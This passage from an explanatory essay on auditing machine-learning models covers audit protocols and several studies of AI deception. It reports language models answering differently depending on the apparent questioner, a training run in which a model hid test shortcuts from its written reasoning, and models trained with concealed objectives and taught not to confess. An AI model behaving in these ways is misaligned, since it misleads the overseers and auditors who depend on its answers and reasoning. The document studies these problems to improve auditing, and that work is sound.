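The third step uses private information retrieval, which relies on a form of encryption that lets a computer calculate with numbers it cannot read. Suppose the table holds the four answers 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends it. The provider multiplies each answer by the encrypted number in the same position and adds the results, which gives 0 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1, still encrypted. Only the auditor can decrypt this total, which is the third answer. The provider does the same calculation for every answer, so it does not know which one the auditor wanted.

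Retrieval takes little time and bandwidth. After setup, one retrieval from a table of 128 kibibytes, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, took about a millisecond and 8 kibibytes of traffic. For an 8-gibibyte table, it took 3.6 seconds. The provider also has to run its model on the whole candidate set, but it reveals no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which matters if the model is a trade secret.

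Godinot and colleagues estimated the benefit on three datasets: credit card customers in CCD, American defendants in COMPAS, and social media posts in HateDay. They trained a model on each and measured its gap. They then assumed that the provider wanted to hide half of that gap, worked out how many answers it would change, and put the number into the detection formula. The audit set was half the size of the candidate set each time. These are the results with 50 canaries:

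| Data and groups compared | True gap | Changed answers, ordinary audit | Changed answers, hidden audit set | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden audit set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCD, gender | 0.028 | 38 | 152 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| CCD, education | 0.044 | 27 | 107 | 14.8% | 27.2% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 20 | 79 | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 39 | 156 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
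| HateDay, language | 0.008 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The HateDay figures are low because the gap is tiny and the smaller group makes up only 8 per cent of the data. In most of the other cases, hiding the audit set nearly doubles the chance of detection, but much of that improvement comes from an assumption about how far the provider would go to game the audit.

### Enough changes, or the fewest?

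A provider that does not know which answers the auditor will read has to reduce the gap across the whole candidate set. It also needs a safety margin, because a random sample may show a larger gap than the full set. The main theorem in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits* concerns a provider that wants to pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ. It gives the number of changes as

(|d| − ε + γ) × N_min, where γ = √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)

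Here d is the gap in the candidate set, N_min is the size of the smaller group in that set, n_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit set, and γ is the safety margin.

The theorem shows that cutting the gap to ε − γ is enough for a provider to pass the audit with the desired probability. A smaller cut may also be enough, because the margin comes from a general inequality that holds for any pattern of answers and so is wider than most cases require. The formula therefore does not give the minimum number of changes needed to pass.

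The target can also be impossible to reach. For COMPAS by race, the tolerance was 0.082, the smaller group in the audit set had 473 people, and the provider wanted an 80 per cent chance of passing. The formula gives a margin of 0.113, which is larger than the tolerance, so the provider would have to bring the size of the gap below zero. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that this happens in some of their cases, where they instead count the changes needed to remove the gap completely. According to the published figures, it happens in all seven of their comparisons. The ordinary audit is therefore tested against a provider that hides half its gap, and the new protocol against one that hides all of it. That difference doubles the share of false answers and accounts for the whole increase in detection.

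A rough but more realistic estimate for COMPAS by race assumes that the sampling error follows a bell curve and is as large as it can be for groups of this size. The provider would then need a margin of about 0.017 for an 80 per cent chance of passing, and would have to change about 94 answers instead of 156. Fifty canaries would catch the provider about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent in the ordinary audit and the published 90 per cent. A narrower margin derived in an appendix to the paper makes the target reachable in this case with 143 changes, but that number is again sufficient for passing, not a minimum.

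A larger candidate set does not help by itself either. The provider has to change more answers, but the share of answers that are false stays the same, and a canary's chance of hitting a false answer depends on that share.

The protocol stops a provider from correcting exactly the cases the auditor will check, as Meta did with its search results, but the provider can still falsify answers throughout the candidate set, which is known to both sides. Godinot and colleagues list this among the limitations. They would prefer an API that runs a committed model on encrypted queries, which would remove the need to agree on a candidate set but would be much slower.

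### Switching models after the audit

A provider can also answer every question truthfully and change the model afterwards. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention a study of political polarisation on Facebook that drew criticism when discrepancies emerged between the recommendation algorithm's behaviour before and during the study. Such a change can undermine the findings even if it is unintentional.

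*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) introduced manipulation-proofness as a guarantee against such gaming. If the provider changes its model after the audit, the new model has to repeat the old answers, because the auditor can ask the same questions again at any time, but it can behave differently on every other input. The provider could therefore change the demographic parity gap by at most the difference between the highest and lowest gaps among all the models it might use that give those same answers. The audit is manipulation-proof if that difference is below a chosen limit.

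Auditors can achieve this with few questions if they know the model is simple. Suppose a bank approves everyone whose income is at or above a threshold, which is a multiple of 1,000 from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The auditor first asks about an income of 500,000. If the bank approves, the auditor asks about 250,000, and if it refuses, about 750,000. Each answer roughly halves the number of possible thresholds, so ten questions are enough to find the right one, and the bank cannot move it later without contradicting an earlier answer. An auditor who asked about random incomes would need far more questions.

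This advantage disappears with flexible models, as Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* They consider models that can fit any labelling, meaning any pattern of approvals and refusals across the whole population. The answer for one applicant then reveals nothing about the answer for another. If the audit covers a share s₁ of one group and s₀ of the other, the range of gaps that remains possible is

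2 − (s₁ + s₀)

The range starts at 2 because the gap can be anything from −1 to 1. An audit that covers 10 per cent of each group reduces the range only to 1.8, and it would have to cover 95 per cent of each group to reduce the range to 0.1. The formula depends only on these shares and not on which applicants the auditor chooses, so no strategy for choosing questions can beat random sampling with the same number of people from each group. The same limit applies if the auditor doesn't know what kind of model the provider uses, because every pattern is then possible.

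The figure of 1.8 comes from an extreme pair of models. Outside the audit set, one approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other, and the second does the reverse. A bank that lent like that would lose a lot of money. The formula measures what the audit cannot rule out, which may be far more than any provider would want to do.

Real models cannot fit every pattern, so the 2024 paper also examines models with limited flexibility. One is a toy model that memorises the answers for 500 people out of 1,000 and refuses everyone else. Even an audit of the 300 best-chosen people leaves a range of about 1. The paper also tests 500 configurations of four common types of model on three datasets, auditing 10 per cent of each dataset. On the two larger datasets, linear models and perceptrons, another simple type, left little room for manipulation. On the smallest dataset, with 395 students, even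 simple models were hard to audit because they could closely fit such a small number of people. In general, the more flexible the model, the more its provider could change after the audit.

Even when the provider is honest, choosing queries well can reduce the number an auditor needs only so far. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves a minimum for auditors who choose each query based on earlier answers. With fewer queries, any such auditor's conclusions will be wrong too often for at least one combination of population and model.

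If a provider commits to its weights before the audit and later proves that its answers come from those weights, only one model is possible, however flexible that type of model is. Queries alone cannot provide that assurance, and the 2024 paper expresses the hope that regulators will get more than black-box access.

### What the auditor knows in advance

An auditor who knows roughly what a good model should answer may be able to recognise false answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues represent this prior knowledge as a set of models the auditor considers plausible. The auditor then checks whether the answers are fair and whether a plausible model could have given them.

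Checking whether answers are plausible gives no protection if the provider knows what the auditor considers plausible. The provider can then submit a set of answers that is both plausible and fair. At least one such set must exist, because otherwise the auditor would know that the model was unfair before asking anything. A regulator that checks a provider's answers against a public benchmark therefore cannot rely on the benchmark to expose manipulation.

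Private data can help an auditor detect manipulation. Suppose an auditor has collected 1,000 loan applications, knows the correct decision for each, and has not shown them to the bank. Good models get about 15 per cent wrong, so the auditor rejects any set of answers with more than 150 errors. If the bank's real model makes 140 errors, the bank can turn only ten correct answers into wrong ones without being rejected. The method fails if the correct decisions already satisfy demographic parity, because the bank can then make its answers fairer without moving them away from the auditor's data.

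Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this on census data from Minnesota, where models predicted whether people had jobs, and on photographs of celebrities. They found that a provider could often hide a gap between groups of 10 to 20 percentage points, enough to conceal nearly all of the original unfairness. They then set a limit on errors based on the most accurate model available for each task, and increased the audit from 100 queries to 5,000. For a model that detects smiles, the gap that a provider could hide shrank towards zero. In the other three cases it levelled off above zero, so more queries eventually stopped helping.

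The difference comes from how predictable the task is. Good models make similar predictions about who is smiling, so the auditor can set a strict limit. Their predictions about who has a job vary more, which leaves room for false answers that look like ordinary errors. Loan repayment is probably closer to the employment case. A lending auditor also lacks some of the correct answers, because nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

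### Several auditors, some of them dishonest

A single auditor may not have enough realistic queries. Hospitals hold patient records and employers hold job applications, but each organisation's files cover only part of the population, and it cannot simply hand them to the others. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), each organisation queries the model with its own cases and shares only four counts: the number of queries and the number of favourable decisions for each of two groups.

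The auditors have to add up their counts rather than average their gaps. Suppose one auditor finds that a bank's model approves 80 of 100 applicants from group 1 and 9 of 10 from group 0, a gap of −0.1. A second auditor, in a poorer region, finds that it approves 2 of 10 from group 1 and 30 of 100 from group 0, also a gap of −0.1. The combined counts are 82 of 110 and 39 of 110, a gap of about +0.39. Demographic parity is defined over the whole population, so +0.39 is the right answer, although the bank could fairly point out that it approves group 0 more often within each region.

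Auditors' individual results can vary widely depending on the data they hold. Biswas and colleagues divided online comments among 20 simulated auditors, who checked whether a language model labelled comments about Christians and Muslims as toxic at different rates. When the auditors held similar comments, the middle 90 per cent of their estimates of the gap covered a range of 0.14. When they held very different comments, the range was 1.81, and many auditors got the direction of the gap wrong.

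When auditors share only counts, the files are protected, but nobody can check the counts, so an auditor secretly working for the provider can invent them. The true gap in the toxicity test was −0.23, and with no defence a single dishonest auditor among 21 eventually brought the combined estimate within the tolerance. Three dishonest auditors did so after about a tenth of the rounds. Standard statistical defences discard results far from the others, but this also excludes honest auditors with unusual populations, whose data the joint audit needs most.

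Biswas and colleagues instead compare each auditor with its own past reports. Every auditor sends a fixed number of queries per round, and an honest one draws them at random from the same files, so its results should stay fairly steady. Suppose an auditor's earlier reports show the model approving 40 per cent of group 1, and its next report shows 55 approvals out of 100. The expected number is 40, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 4.9, so the report is 3.1 standard deviations away. Its weight in the total is 1/(1 + 3.1)², or about 6 per cent. A report of 45 approvals would have a weight of about 25 per cent. The software also checks the other group's approval rate and the mix of the two groups in the same way, and uses the largest of the three deviations.

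In tests with two language models and two datasets, the defence reduced the average error by up to 78 per cent compared with no defence. Very unfair and moderately unfair models never passed, even when 49 per cent of the auditors were dishonest. Models just outside the tolerance were the hardest cases because a small shift is enough to change the verdict, but the defence at least halved the error there too.

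These results apply to dishonest auditors who keep adjusting their figures as honest figures arrive and who do not work together. The method checks whether an auditor is consistent, not whether it is truthful. It also assumes that the provider cannot tell the auditors' queries from those of ordinary users. That is more plausible for queries from 20 organisations than for a regulator's announced audit, but Meta identified the searches that mattered in Japan.

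### When the model itself adjusts to the questioner

A language model may also answer differently depending on who seems to be asking, even if nobody at the provider intended it.

Researchers often test language models for political bias with a fixed questionnaire, and the results usually place leading models on the left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that part of this measured bias comes from models accommodating the auditor. Language models tend to adapt their answers to the views they attribute to a user, and a political questionnaire gives clues about the kind of person who would send it.

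*User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, published by the research organisation Transluce in August 2026, varied who the user appeared to be. The researchers created 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They supplied the identities through Claude Code, a programming tool that can include the user's email address in the text the model receives, and added a short note with the user's name and occupation.

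Zhong and colleagues paired each identity with the same items, about 100 in each of four tasks. The model predicted whether it would stick to its own choice in an ethical dilemma, estimated its chance of solving a hard problem, graded another answer, and responded to requests that might or might not be harmful. None of these tasks depends on who the user is. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for grading and Claude Sonnet 5 for the rest, and compared each identity's average with that of the ordinary Americans.

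The average effects were small. For the well-known AI people, the model's confidence that it would stick to its choice was 1.4 percentage points lower, its confidence that it would solve the problem was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. It refused requests about as often as for anyone else. With so many trials, these differences are very unlikely to be chance, but an ordinary audit with a few hundred queries would not detect them.

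A few people had a much larger effect. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence in its own choice fell by 5 points, and it treated 7.3 percentage points fewer of the borderline requests as suspicious. For Emily Bender, another well-known name, it treated 14 points more of them as suspicious. The five people with the largest overall effect were all safety researchers, who made up only 23 of the 280 identities. Zhong and colleagues found no evidence that any of these people had sought special treatment and consider the effect an accident of training.

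A follow-up experiment covered 24 models from six families, using Askell's identity and four comparison identities. Confidence fell in 22 of the 24 models, and the fall was statistically significant in 16. This test probably overstates the typical effect, because Askell was chosen for her large effect in the first experiment. When the experiment was repeated with all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, safety researchers again filled eight of the top ten places, but Askell came 45th.

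Reading the model's written reasoning would seldom reveal any of this. In the main experiment, Zhong and colleagues found mentions of the user's identity in the reasoning for 0.84 per cent of the trials they checked, and mentions of a possible test in 1.5 per cent. Mentions of the user were far more common in some older models, reaching 64 per cent for GLM-4.6. They were below 3 per cent in the newest GPT and Claude models tested, although those models' answers still shifted.

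Zhong and colleagues mostly measured what models say about themselves and how they grade, not how well they carry out important work. A pilot study found no effect on tasks with clear right answers, so decisions based on firm rules may be less affected than those that call for judgement. Their study also does not show that any model was trying to pass an audit.

Even so, the people whose names had the largest effects do the kind of work that leads to safety audits. Proof that the provider is serving the audited weights would not help, because the same weights can give different answers to different names. An auditor can use the study's design to measure the effect, sending the same questions under its own name and under a range of ordinary names. If the answers differ, those given to the ordinary names better indicate how the model treats the public.

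## What does access beyond queries add, and does openness help attackers?

An auditor who sends one loan application under several names can measure how much the name affects the decision, but can't tell why from the answers alone. Finding the cause usually takes access to the model's internals or to the company that built it. Companies are reluctant to give that access because they want to protect trade secrets and worry that people who know how a system works will find ways to cheat it.

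### Levels of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) place grey-box access between black-box and white-box access. A grey-box auditor sees some internal information, such as the probabilities from which a language model picks its words. A white-box auditor sees the weights, activations and gradients, and can train the model further (fine-tuning). A gradient shows how much the output would change if each number that goes into it changed slightly. Casper and colleagues add outside-the-box access to material around the model, such as training data, code and the developer's own test results, which an auditor can have without access to the weights.

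Applied to the bank, with documents and staff as separate levels, the scheme looks like this:

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Matched applicants get different answers | Why, and what happens in untested cases |
| Probabilities | Small differences in treatment, from few queries | What inside the model causes them |
| Weights and activations | Whether the model represents an applicant's old district, and whether that affects decisions | How the model came to do so |
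| Training data | Which past loans could have taught it the penalty | Whether the finished model applies the penalty |
| Documents | What the bank knew about the problem and did about it | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Staff | Whether people follow the written procedures, and what the tests missed | What staff do not know or will not discuss |

Access to a model's output probabilities mainly reduces the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose a language model refuses an application 30 per cent of the time, and the same application with a different address 34 per cent of the time. An auditor who sees only the answers needs about 2,100 of them for each address to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the model answers at once, without reasoning first, an auditor who sees the probability of the word "refuse" needs one query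 for each address.

Weights are most useful for finding failures that nobody has described yet. An image from the luggage scanner might consist of 150,000 numbers. Without the weights, an auditor can find out which numbers matter by changing them one at a time, which takes 150,000 queries. With the weights, a computer can calculate the whole gradient in one backward pass, which takes only a few times as much work as producing one answer. Casper and colleagues observe that many black-box attacks are inefficient ways of estimating this gradient.

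Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model retains after its developer has trained it to refuse. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. An auditor who only queries the model may see refusals and conclude that it has lost the ability.

Researchers disagree about which type of access includes fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts it as grey-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts it as outside-the-box access, along with documentation and logs. A contract that promises an auditor "grey-box access" therefore may or may not cover fine-tuning, so it would be safer to list the permitted operations.

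Outside researchers mostly work with black-box access, while a company's own teams may see everything, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* says that deeper access is highly limited for outsiders and depends on the developer's discretion. Some companies have lobbied to keep outside access limited. Casper and colleagues report that Google, in 2021 comments on the draft EU AI Act, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code alone, but the rule that training produces is in the weights.

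*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it gives evidence about the actual system, works on any type of model, lets the auditor try new cases, and carries less risk of leaks. The paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice is too strong, because a provider that recognises the auditor's queries can answer them differently. The rest of the argument holds. Training data and documents cannot show what the finished model does with an application, so an auditor who has them still needs to run it. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more than black-box access, and its argument is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position.

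### What staff can add

Outsiders used to test a frontier model shortly before its release, if at all. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the attack on Hugging Face, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Outsiders can't determine this by querying the finished model, but an employee who runs the monitoring might be able to tell them in five minutes.

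In September 2026, frontier companies committed to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out, among other things, whether training encourages models to undermine their own controls (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

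Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access that goes well beyond an API. For six weeks, Transluce's staff can read the models' raw written reasoning, many transcripts of earlier training and test runs, some internal evaluations, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can also test at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI. Transluce still calls this "not comparable" to an employee's access.

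In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed to two gaps in assessors' access to OpenAI. Only two of the four assessing organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots." OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to people not yet approved, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Employees whom the company has approved for interviews may still be less candid with an auditor than with colleagues, so an auditor would learn different things from the messages than from the interviews.

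### Finding the address in a tree and in a network

White-box access helps only as much as the auditor can understand what it reveals. Suppose the bank uses a decision tree, a model that asks a fixed series of questions:

1. Is the applicant's income below 30 thousand? If so, refuse.
2. Has the applicant ever lived in a listed poor district? If not, approve.
3. Is the income at least 70 thousand? If so, approve. Otherwise refuse.

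This tree makes the same decisions as the bank's formula, with its 20-point penalty and its cut-off of 15. An auditor can see from the second question that the tree uses applicants' old addresses. The tree also shows that the penalty changes the decision only for people who have lived in a listed district and earn at least 30 but less than 70 thousand. If 1,000 of the bank's 10,000 applicants fit that description, the auditor can then use data from outside the model to find out how many of those 1,000 are Black.

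A bank might give a neural network 300 facts about each applicant but leave out the address. The network can often infer the address anyway from schools, early employers and telephone codes. The penalty might be spread across 400 neurons, none labeled D, that each lower the score by 0.05 for someone who grew up in a listed district. Together they take away the same 20 points, but an auditor who switched off any one of them would see almost no change.

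A common way to search for such a pattern uses a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations:

1. The auditor runs 2,000 applications through the network, half of them from people who have lived in listed districts, and records the activations.
2. Using 1,000 of these records, a computer trains the probe to tell the two groups apart.
3. The auditor tries the probe on the other 1,000. If it is right about 50 per cent of the time, it is guessing. At 90 per cent, the activations clearly contain information about the district.
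4. The auditor removes the pattern that the probe found and runs the network again. If more people from listed districts now get loans, the network was probably using that pattern.

The last step is necessary because a network can contain information that has no effect on its decisions. Even then, the result can mislead, because people from poor districts also tend to have lower incomes. Removing the pattern may erase some of what the network has computed about income, and approvals could rise for that reason. The tree doesn't have these problems.

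Casper and colleagues give an example in which a probe, a classifier that reads a model's activations, could reveal more than queries could. An auditor wants to know whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to a user's politics. Even if thousands of matched questions turn up no instance, one may still exist. But if no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, the chatbot could not be adjusting its answers to that. In practice, an auditor can show only that the classifiers it tried have failed, and a more elaborate one might succeed.

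### Should a high-stakes decision depend on a model nobody can read?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people usually should not use opaque models for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that people who deploy these models often assume, without checking, that a readable one would be less accurate. For data with meaningful variables, such as income and past defaults, the difference in accuracy is often small or absent. In one of her examples, three rules that used only age, sex and the number of earlier offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending.

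Rudin also objected to the usual compromise of keeping the opaque model and adding a simpler one to explain it. The explanation cannot match the original everywhere; if it did, nobody would need the original. If the two agree in 90 per cent of cases, a bank with 100,000 applicants a year has 10,000 for whom the explanation gives a different decision from the original model's, and therefore the wrong reason too. Rudin proposed that nobody should deploy a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs equally well.

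This argument faces several objections. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tabular data. Nobody has a short list of rules that finds a pistol in an X-ray image or reads a lending policy. Where the opaque model is more accurate, even one percentage point gives a bank with 100,000 applicants a year 1,000 more correct decisions, some of them for applicants the simple model would have wrongly refused. Even a decision tree is hardly readable once it has 500 branches. Competitors can copy a readable rule, and applicants can learn how to get round it. A readable rule can also be unfair. The district penalty is easy to see in the bank's tree, and the three rules that match COMPAS treat young men differently from young women.

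Rudin's proposal still seems right as a burden of proof on the bank for the loan model. The data are tabular, and the bank can easily train a readable model alongside the network and report how much accuracy it would lose by using the readable one. If it would lose none, its only reasons for choosing the network work against the applicant. A bank that uses a language model as an agent has no readable model to use instead, so its auditors have to work with whatever evidence they can get from inside the language model.

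### Feature attributions and written reasoning

A feature attribution divides responsibility for a decision among the inputs. A simple version compares the applicant with the average applicant. Suppose the bank's applicants earn 60 thousand on average and 20 per cent of them have lived in a listed district, so the average score is 0.5 × 60 − 20 × 0.2 = 26. The refused applicant, who earns 50 thousand and grew up in a listed district, scored 5. Of the 21 points he is short, his income accounts for 0.5 × 10 = 5 and his old address for 20 × 0.8 = 16. For a network, software estimates these shares by changing inputs or by using gradients. Attributions can mislead, so an auditor should treat them as suggestions about what to test.

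Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a much richer explanation. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether that explanation is faithful by adding hints about the answer to the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to fit a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

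At that rate, a transcript that doesn't mention a hint is very weak evidence that the model didn't use it. If a model uses a hint in 40 of 100 cases and mentions it in only 10 of those, 90 transcripts don't mention it. The model still used the hint in 30 of those 90, so reading a transcript with no mention lowers an auditor's estimate of the probability that the hint was used only from 40 to 33 per cent.

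Finding an admission is more informative. Naru News also describes OpenAI research in which a monitor looked for cases where a model ended software tests early so that they seemed to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60 per cent of these cases, and one that also read the model's reasoning caught 95 per cent.

Training can destroy that advantage. Google's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures. Open discussion of shortcuts, which Google measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61 per cent, while features of the solutions that go with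 shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If those features reflect the number of shortcuts reasonably well, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the beginning there were 1,260 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459. An auditor who counted suspicious words would have reported that cheating had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where Google had hidden the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

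This was a single small run, and the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. The result does give auditors of language models a reason to ask whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the written reasoning. They can find out only from the training records or from the people who ran the training.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is computing by examining its internals, without relying on the network's own account. To test whether this works, they can plant a secret in a model and see whether auditors find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by training a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. One invented flaw was that they gave recipes higher grades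 for including chocolate, so the language model added chocolate where it did not belong. It also learned not to admit that it was exploiting these flaws.

Four teams then had three days to find the hidden objective. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. Their methods included searching the training data, trying to trick the model into revealing the objective, and using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into patterns that people can often recognise. The fourth team had only API access and failed.

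This result supports deeper access, but only weakly. If access had made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that it was the API team. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so the experiment could not show how much each helped.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment that tested some of the tools separately. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, producing 56 models. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right, and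 the agent had 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| What the agent had | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat plus sampling of the user's side, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Chat plus prefilling, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Chat plus "honesty" steering of the activations | 22.3% |

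In text completion, the model continues a piece of text outside the usual chat format. Sampling the user's side means having the model write the user's next message, and prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer for it. None of these methods requires access to the weights, but an ordinary chat window doesn't allow them. Without a helper model to write the prompts, the three methods did no better than chat alone.

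The tools that needed access to the model's internals were disappointing. On average, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any model type. Honesty steering, which adds a pattern to a model's activations intended to make it more truthful, made the agent perform considerably worse.

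Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent still failed with some tools even when they turned up relevant evidence. It used the tool too little, could not separate the evidence from the noise, or did not turn it into the right guess. A stronger agent or an experienced person might do better, and both the agent and the audited models are well behind those of late 2026. Newer models may also be better at concealment. The benchmark suggests that this matters, because tools that had helped on easier models often did harm on models trained more strongly against confession.

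When these tools find nothing, that is still poor evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour, because the best tool missed the behaviour in 42 per cent of runs. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark cannot show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. These results do not contradict Casper and colleagues, who describe what deeper access makes possible and call the thorough analysis of large networks an open challenge. But the results suggest that a regulator with limited bargaining power should ask for flexible sampling and the training data before it presses for the weights.

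### What happens when applicants can read the rule

Banks often defend the secrecy of credit scores by saying that people would otherwise game them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a mathematical game. It begins with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a home predicts success at school, but if schools used it to select pupils, parents could buy books and leave them unread.

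The game has two players. Jury, here the bank, publishes a rule f. Contestant, an applicant with true features x, sees the rule and may change those features to y at a cost of c(x, y). An applicant who gains v from acceptance picks the y that gives the largest value of

v × (1 if f accepts y, otherwise 0) − c(x, y)

and changes nothing if there is nothing to gain. The bank wants the rule to accept exactly those people whose original features deserve it.

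Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least 600 points, and the loan is worth 40 to the applicant. Opening a new credit account adds 20 points and costs the applicant 10 in fees and trouble. Suppose also that smaller accounts add fewer points at the same cost of 0.5 per point. Gaining 80 points would then cost 40, the full value of the loan. Anyone above 520 can therefore reach 600 for less than the loan is worth, without becoming more likely to repay.

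The bank can respond by raising the cutoff to 680. Someone with a true score of 599 would then have to spend 40.5 to gain 81 points, which is more than the loan is worth. Applicants above 600 can still reach the cutoff for less than the loan is worth, so the bank again lends to the right people. But an honest applicant with 620 points, who used to get the loan without spending anything, must now spend 30 on accounts she doesn't need.

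With 1,000 applicants spread evenly between 500 and 700 points, the totals are as follows:

| What the bank announces | Unqualified borrowers | Qualified borrowers | Spent by the unqualified | Spent by the qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bar of 600 | 400 | 500 | 8,000 | 0 |
| A bar of 680 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 8,000 |
| "Either 600 or 680" (it is 600) | 200 | 500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Raising the bar does not reduce the money wasted on pointless accounts, because qualified applicants then pay for them instead of unqualified ones. Hardt and colleagues' definition of success leaves out this waste, since Jury's payoff counts only correct decisions. The table also assumes that all 400 qualified applicants between 600 and 680 know the rule and can afford the accounts. The bank would turn away those who can't, and they are likely to be poorer.

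The last row of the table shows partial disclosure, which *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies. The bank names a set of possible rules that includes the real one, and here applicants think both bars equally likely. Reaching 600 gives them only a 50% chance of a loan. That chance is worth 40 to them, so buying the points is worthwhile only for people above 560. The number of unqualified borrowers falls by half. Some honest people still lose out, because those above 640 find it worthwhile to buy enough points to reach 680 in case the higher bar is the real one. With many possible rules, choosing the best set to announce is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

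Designing a rule that withstands gaming can be just as hard. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for designing one when costs are "separable", meaning that each position is assigned a number and the cost of a move depends only on the numbers at its start and end, as in the loan example. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve is not generally tractable either.

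In experiments on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when people gamed only a little and the method's assumptions about how hard each feature is to change were partly wrong. In one of their examples, a spammer whose message exists to spread a link to malicious software cannot remove the link without defeating the purpose, so the link is a good signal, unlike the books in the attic. This suggests that a bank can publish more of its rule without inviting fraud if it gives less weight to new accounts and more to things that are hard to fake, such as years of repayments.

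### What to publish and what only auditors should see

Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. Applicants who compare their decision letters, for example, can work out roughly where an income threshold lies. But Hardt and colleagues accept that in some cases their analysis may show that good performance requires secrecy.

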